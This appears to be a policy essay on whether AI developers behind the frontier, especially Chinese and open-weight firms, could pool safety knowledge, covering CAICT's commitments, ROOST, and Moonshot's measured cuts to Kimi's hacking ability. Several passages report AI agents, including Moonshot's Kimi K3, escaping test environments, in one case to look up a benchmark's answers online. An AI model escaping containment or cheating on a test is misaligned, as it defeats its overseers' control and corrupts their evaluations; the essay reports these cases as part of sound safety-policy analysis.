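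The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, drafted the commitments and collects examples of how companies carry them out. By July 2025, 18 companies had contributed, and CAICT had published 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the practices relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies. A firm could learn from them that its rivals have emergency plans, but not what happened when a rival had to use one.

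CAICT agrees, in its 2026 report on AI safety governance (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*), that the industry does not yet have a mechanism for sharing safety knowledge. Data on vulnerabilities, case histories and defences are scattered among companies, so most firms that run into a problem can't learn from others that have faced it. CAICT is building a database of AI vulnerabilities to which security companies and independent hackers can contribute. This would be much closer to a pool of safety knowledge than the published practices are.

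The alliance also created a shared safety benchmark with more than 30 organisations. The benchmark contains over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods. A small developer would struggle to write so many tests itself. But CAICT complains that the industry puts too little effort into joint testing, and that results from different organisations are hard to compare.

Companies may have signed for reasons other than learning. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that China's industry ministry guides the alliance. The alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that takes part may therefore gain some influence over the next rules, or at least see them early.

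Singer also found that the Chinese commitments closely resemble those that Western labs made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. However, they leave out an important part of the Seoul commitments, in which labs agreed to define dangerous capabilities in advance and decide what to do if a model reached them.

It is unclear whether signing the Chinese commitments has made any company safer. All three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had signed them, and none scored above 0.88 out of 4. But xAI and Mistral, which are not signatories, scored lower than two of the three.

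### The AI Alliance and ROOST

The AI Alliance began with a broad mix of companies, universities and public bodies. Datanami (2023) lists Intel, AMD, Hugging Face, NASA and the physics laboratory CERN among them. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) observed that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. IBM said sharing information would help the community identify and reduce risks before a product's release, according to Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023).

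That nearly describes a safety pool, but the achievements IBM pointed to at the launch help people develop AI and contain no obvious safety lessons. Fortune (2023) mentions an open model that IBM and NASA had built to analyse geographical data, and a set of tools for AI developers that IBM had built with Meta. The founders had also not yet decided how to govern the group.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) started with $28 million, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. Its backers include Google, OpenAI and the gaming platform Roblox. The Star's *Google and OpenAI back new safety tools to combat child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that ROOST offers firms free tools they could not otherwise afford or build, mainly for detecting, reviewing and reporting child sexual abuse material.

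ROOST's results are easier to see than those of the other two groups. In June 2026 it released version 1.0 of Coop, free child-safety software for online platforms. It also runs a community for open safety models. One of these models, PolicyLM from the company Musubi, takes a platform's own rules as input and scores content from 0 to 1 for each type of violation. In November ROOST announced a study of how well existing tools detect child abuse material, which will also produce a guide to evaluating them.

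Small firms can use these products straight away, but the tools mostly deal with what people post or generate online. They would be little help to a developer whose model had broken out of its test environment.

### What open-weight developers may know

Open-weight developers have to protect models they no longer control. CAICT notes that simple safeguards developers add do not work well for open models, because harm can arise anywhere along the complex chain of people who adapt and use them.

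Installation errors are one example. Many people run DeepSeek's models on their own machines with a program called Ollama. CAICT reports that Ollama by default left a network connection open without requiring a password, so strangers could steal data, feed the system false information or shut it down. Closed labs have less chance to learn about such errors because their customers do not install the models themselves.

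Customers may know things that the developer doesn't. Mistral objected that the safety index penalises open models, even though business users can build the controls they need (reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). This is a fair point about careful businesses, but criminals will not add controls. If Mistral's customers build their own controls, evidence about which ones work is spread among those customers, and a club could collect it.

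Trailing developers' models also cause incidents. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. The agents that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further, but pooled records of all these cases might show what the failures had in common.

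The leading labs have some experience with open models. In 2025, for example, ROOST held an event where outside developers could test and modify an open safety model from OpenAI. But the leading labs keep their strongest models closed, so they have less experience protecting a highly capable model that anyone can alter.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

Moonshot, which was not among the 22 Chinese signatories, has published one of the few measurements of how well a safeguard for open models works. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes what the company did:

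1. It traced the ability to two sources, security material in the general data from the middle of training and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning.
2. It removed both from the training of the release version but kept the general coding tasks.
3. It compared that version with one trained without the cuts. Each had to attack software such as the Linux kernel through a recently disclosed flaw, given the source code, a short hint and the program itself. To succeed, it had to make the program run code of its choice.

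The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But most of the new ability remained, because the new training had added about 57 percentage points to the previous model K3's 33.3%, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of them.

A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, although the security tasks in its training cast some doubt on this. Either way, other developers that planned to rely on removing data alone now have good reason to look for additional methods.

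The comparison leaves out the danger that most concerns open-weight developers, which is that anyone who downloads the model can train it on hacking exercises. Moonshot's figures do not show how much training it would take to get back to 90.5%. The cuts would stop only unskilled attackers if a few hours were enough, but they would be much more useful if it took months and a large computing budget. Moonshot also used its own test, so other developers can't be sure they would get similar results.

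One company also cannot do much alone, because an attacker can choose the better of the available models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's cuts therefore lowered the best score available from these two models by less than five points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. If DeepSeek's score had also fallen by 9.5 points, the best available would have been Moonshot's 81%, about twice the reduction. So open-weight developers have a reason to act together even if none of them can teach the others anything.

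### Whether trailing developers know different things

The Chinese signatories do different kinds of work, so they have probably not all learned the same lessons. Security companies such as Qi An-Xin see attacks on many customers, phone makers run small models on people's devices, and DeepSeek and Zhipu train large models. CAICT's description of scattered data also suggests that the signatories know different things, although it concerns where the information is kept and does not show how much of it overlaps.

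Companies that train large models may have less to teach one another, especially if they learned from the same leading company. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking, so the copied answers would contain few examples of it. In tests by the US and British governments, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to CAISI, the American testing centre.

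Developers that copied the same model could all inherit its blind spots, but they would probably not share them for long. On Moonshot's own test, hacking ability rose from 33.3% to 81% between K3 and K3.1 Pro, even with the cuts. Further training gave the company experience that it could not have got by copying Anthropic's answers.

### Keeping benefits for members

Free research leaves a club with less to offer exclusively to its members. In the scattered example without the leader, the best-informed of the four remaining firms gained 30 lessons and the least-informed gained 60. If the leader has already published 60 of the 100 lessons, chosen at random, and everyone has learned them, those gains fall to about 12 and 24. A membership fee that was worth paying before may no longer be.

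Trailing developers also publish. Moonshot publicly announced its hacking scores, so competitors got them for free. The AI Alliance has a similar problem, since non-members can use any open software or research it produces.

ROOST avoids the problem because donors pay for it. François wrote in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* that the organisation exists so that safety infrastructure "isn't locked behind proprietary walls". A group like this needs no exclusive benefits, but it could struggle if its donors lost interest.

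A club that lived on its members' fees could keep some things to itself:

- practical help, such as an engineer on loan from another member
- secret test questions
- early warnings about attacks.

Early warnings are the most awkward of these. If members hear of a flaw in common software and outsiders don't, the outsiders' users stay exposed, and an accident among them could damage the reputation of open models in general. A reasonable compromise would be to tell members first and everyone else a few weeks later. Members would then have time to prepare, which is valuable when an attack moves fast.

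### Keeping out firms that only want the label

Signing the Chinese commitments requires very little of a company. Four of the 22 signatories apparently had not contributed to the published practices by July 2025, and CAICT still described outside checks on the disclosures as something for the future. Without such checks, the commitments are open to adverse selection, as Responsible Care was. American companies' promises have had similar weaknesses. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they keep such promises.

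Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison that Moonshot made. A club could require this comparison for entry and have an outside body run the test. Having to train two versions of its model and perhaps reveal an embarrassing result would probably deter a firm that only wanted the label. The expense might also deter a careful start-up with little money. The club could let small firms run the comparison on a smaller model, or apply the rule only above a certain level of capability.

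Such rules would raise the minimum standard among open-weight developers, which could matter more than the lessons they exchange. Business customers can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so a certificate backed by a real test would help them. Shared testing would also make the standard cheaper to meet.

### Missing experience and political barriers

Even a well-run club would usually learn about new dangers late, because the best open-weight model trails the frontier by about three months on Raschka's measure. Members could read the leaders' public reports in the meantime, but not the unpublished details of what had gone wrong or which defences had failed.

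Politics could also divide developers that pool safety knowledge. Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and the US and Chinese governments have both made cooperation more difficult. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that the US had barred it from having. In October China proposed its own export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict those of AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If the draft becomes law, a Chinese developer might need permission to send a foreign partner some tools for testing whether a model can hack.

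Some contacts have survived. Zhipu signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. In July 2025 the Chinese organisers added a promise to exchange experience and good practice internationally. City News Service reported in *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) that CAICT had launched an initiative on the safety of open models with a UN agency and the British Standards Institution.

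The most likely outcome is probably one club in China and another elsewhere, with limited exchange between them. They could fairly easily share incident formats and general advice on protecting open models, but not details of working attacks.

### What laggards could offer the leaders

A club would be much more useful if the leading labs shared their warnings, even if they learned nothing in return. Google and OpenAI already support ROOST on roughly these terms, but they risk almost nothing by doing so, because tools for finding child abuse material reveal little about how to train a frontier model. Warnings about what the next generation of models can do would be far more sensitive, and the leading labs would probably want something in exchange.

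Developers behind the frontier could offer to limit what they release. Moonshot already has such a limit. AsiaOne reported that the company does not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

In this form, the limit does little for a leading lab. A developer behind the frontier can't extend the frontier, so the promise doesn't restrict Moonshot until it catches up. The limit also rises whenever a closed lab releases a model that is better at hacking.

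A fixed delay would be worth more. Suppose open-weight developers agreed not to release a model until a closed model with the same hacking ability had been public for 180 days, instead of about 90. Defenders would have roughly three more months to find and repair flaws with the closed models before attackers got an open-weight model with similar abilities. If this cut the yearly chance of a major attack from 2% to 1%, and such an attack would cost a leading lab $10 billion, the delay would be worth $100 million a year to the lab. The lab could then afford to share lessons even if the leakage cost it up to that amount.

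Open-weight developers would lose customers during the delay, some of them to the leaders. A regulator might therefore see the agreement as a way for strong companies to pay off cheaper competitors, much like a drug company paying a maker of generics to wait. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that is rarely reviewed for security. A delay would also hold up that work, unless the leaders gave those organisations cheap access to closed models.

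Laggards could also offer inspection rights. Before a release, inspectors could measure a model's hacking ability and then try to restore any that the developer had removed. If they could also examine the training data, they might be able to tell whether the developer had copied a leader's model. Leaders would value that, but a developer that had copied a model would have a strong reason to refuse. Few laggards would accept a rival's staff as inspectors, and Chinese developers would probably not accept US government inspectors, so leaders and laggards would need an inspection body that both trusted.

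A limit on a model's abilities is unusually easy to check once the weights are public, because anyone can download them and run the agreed test. Outsiders need a closed lab's permission to see what it is training. The check comes too late to stop a dangerous release, but the leading labs would soon know that a member had broken the agreement and could stop sending it warnings.
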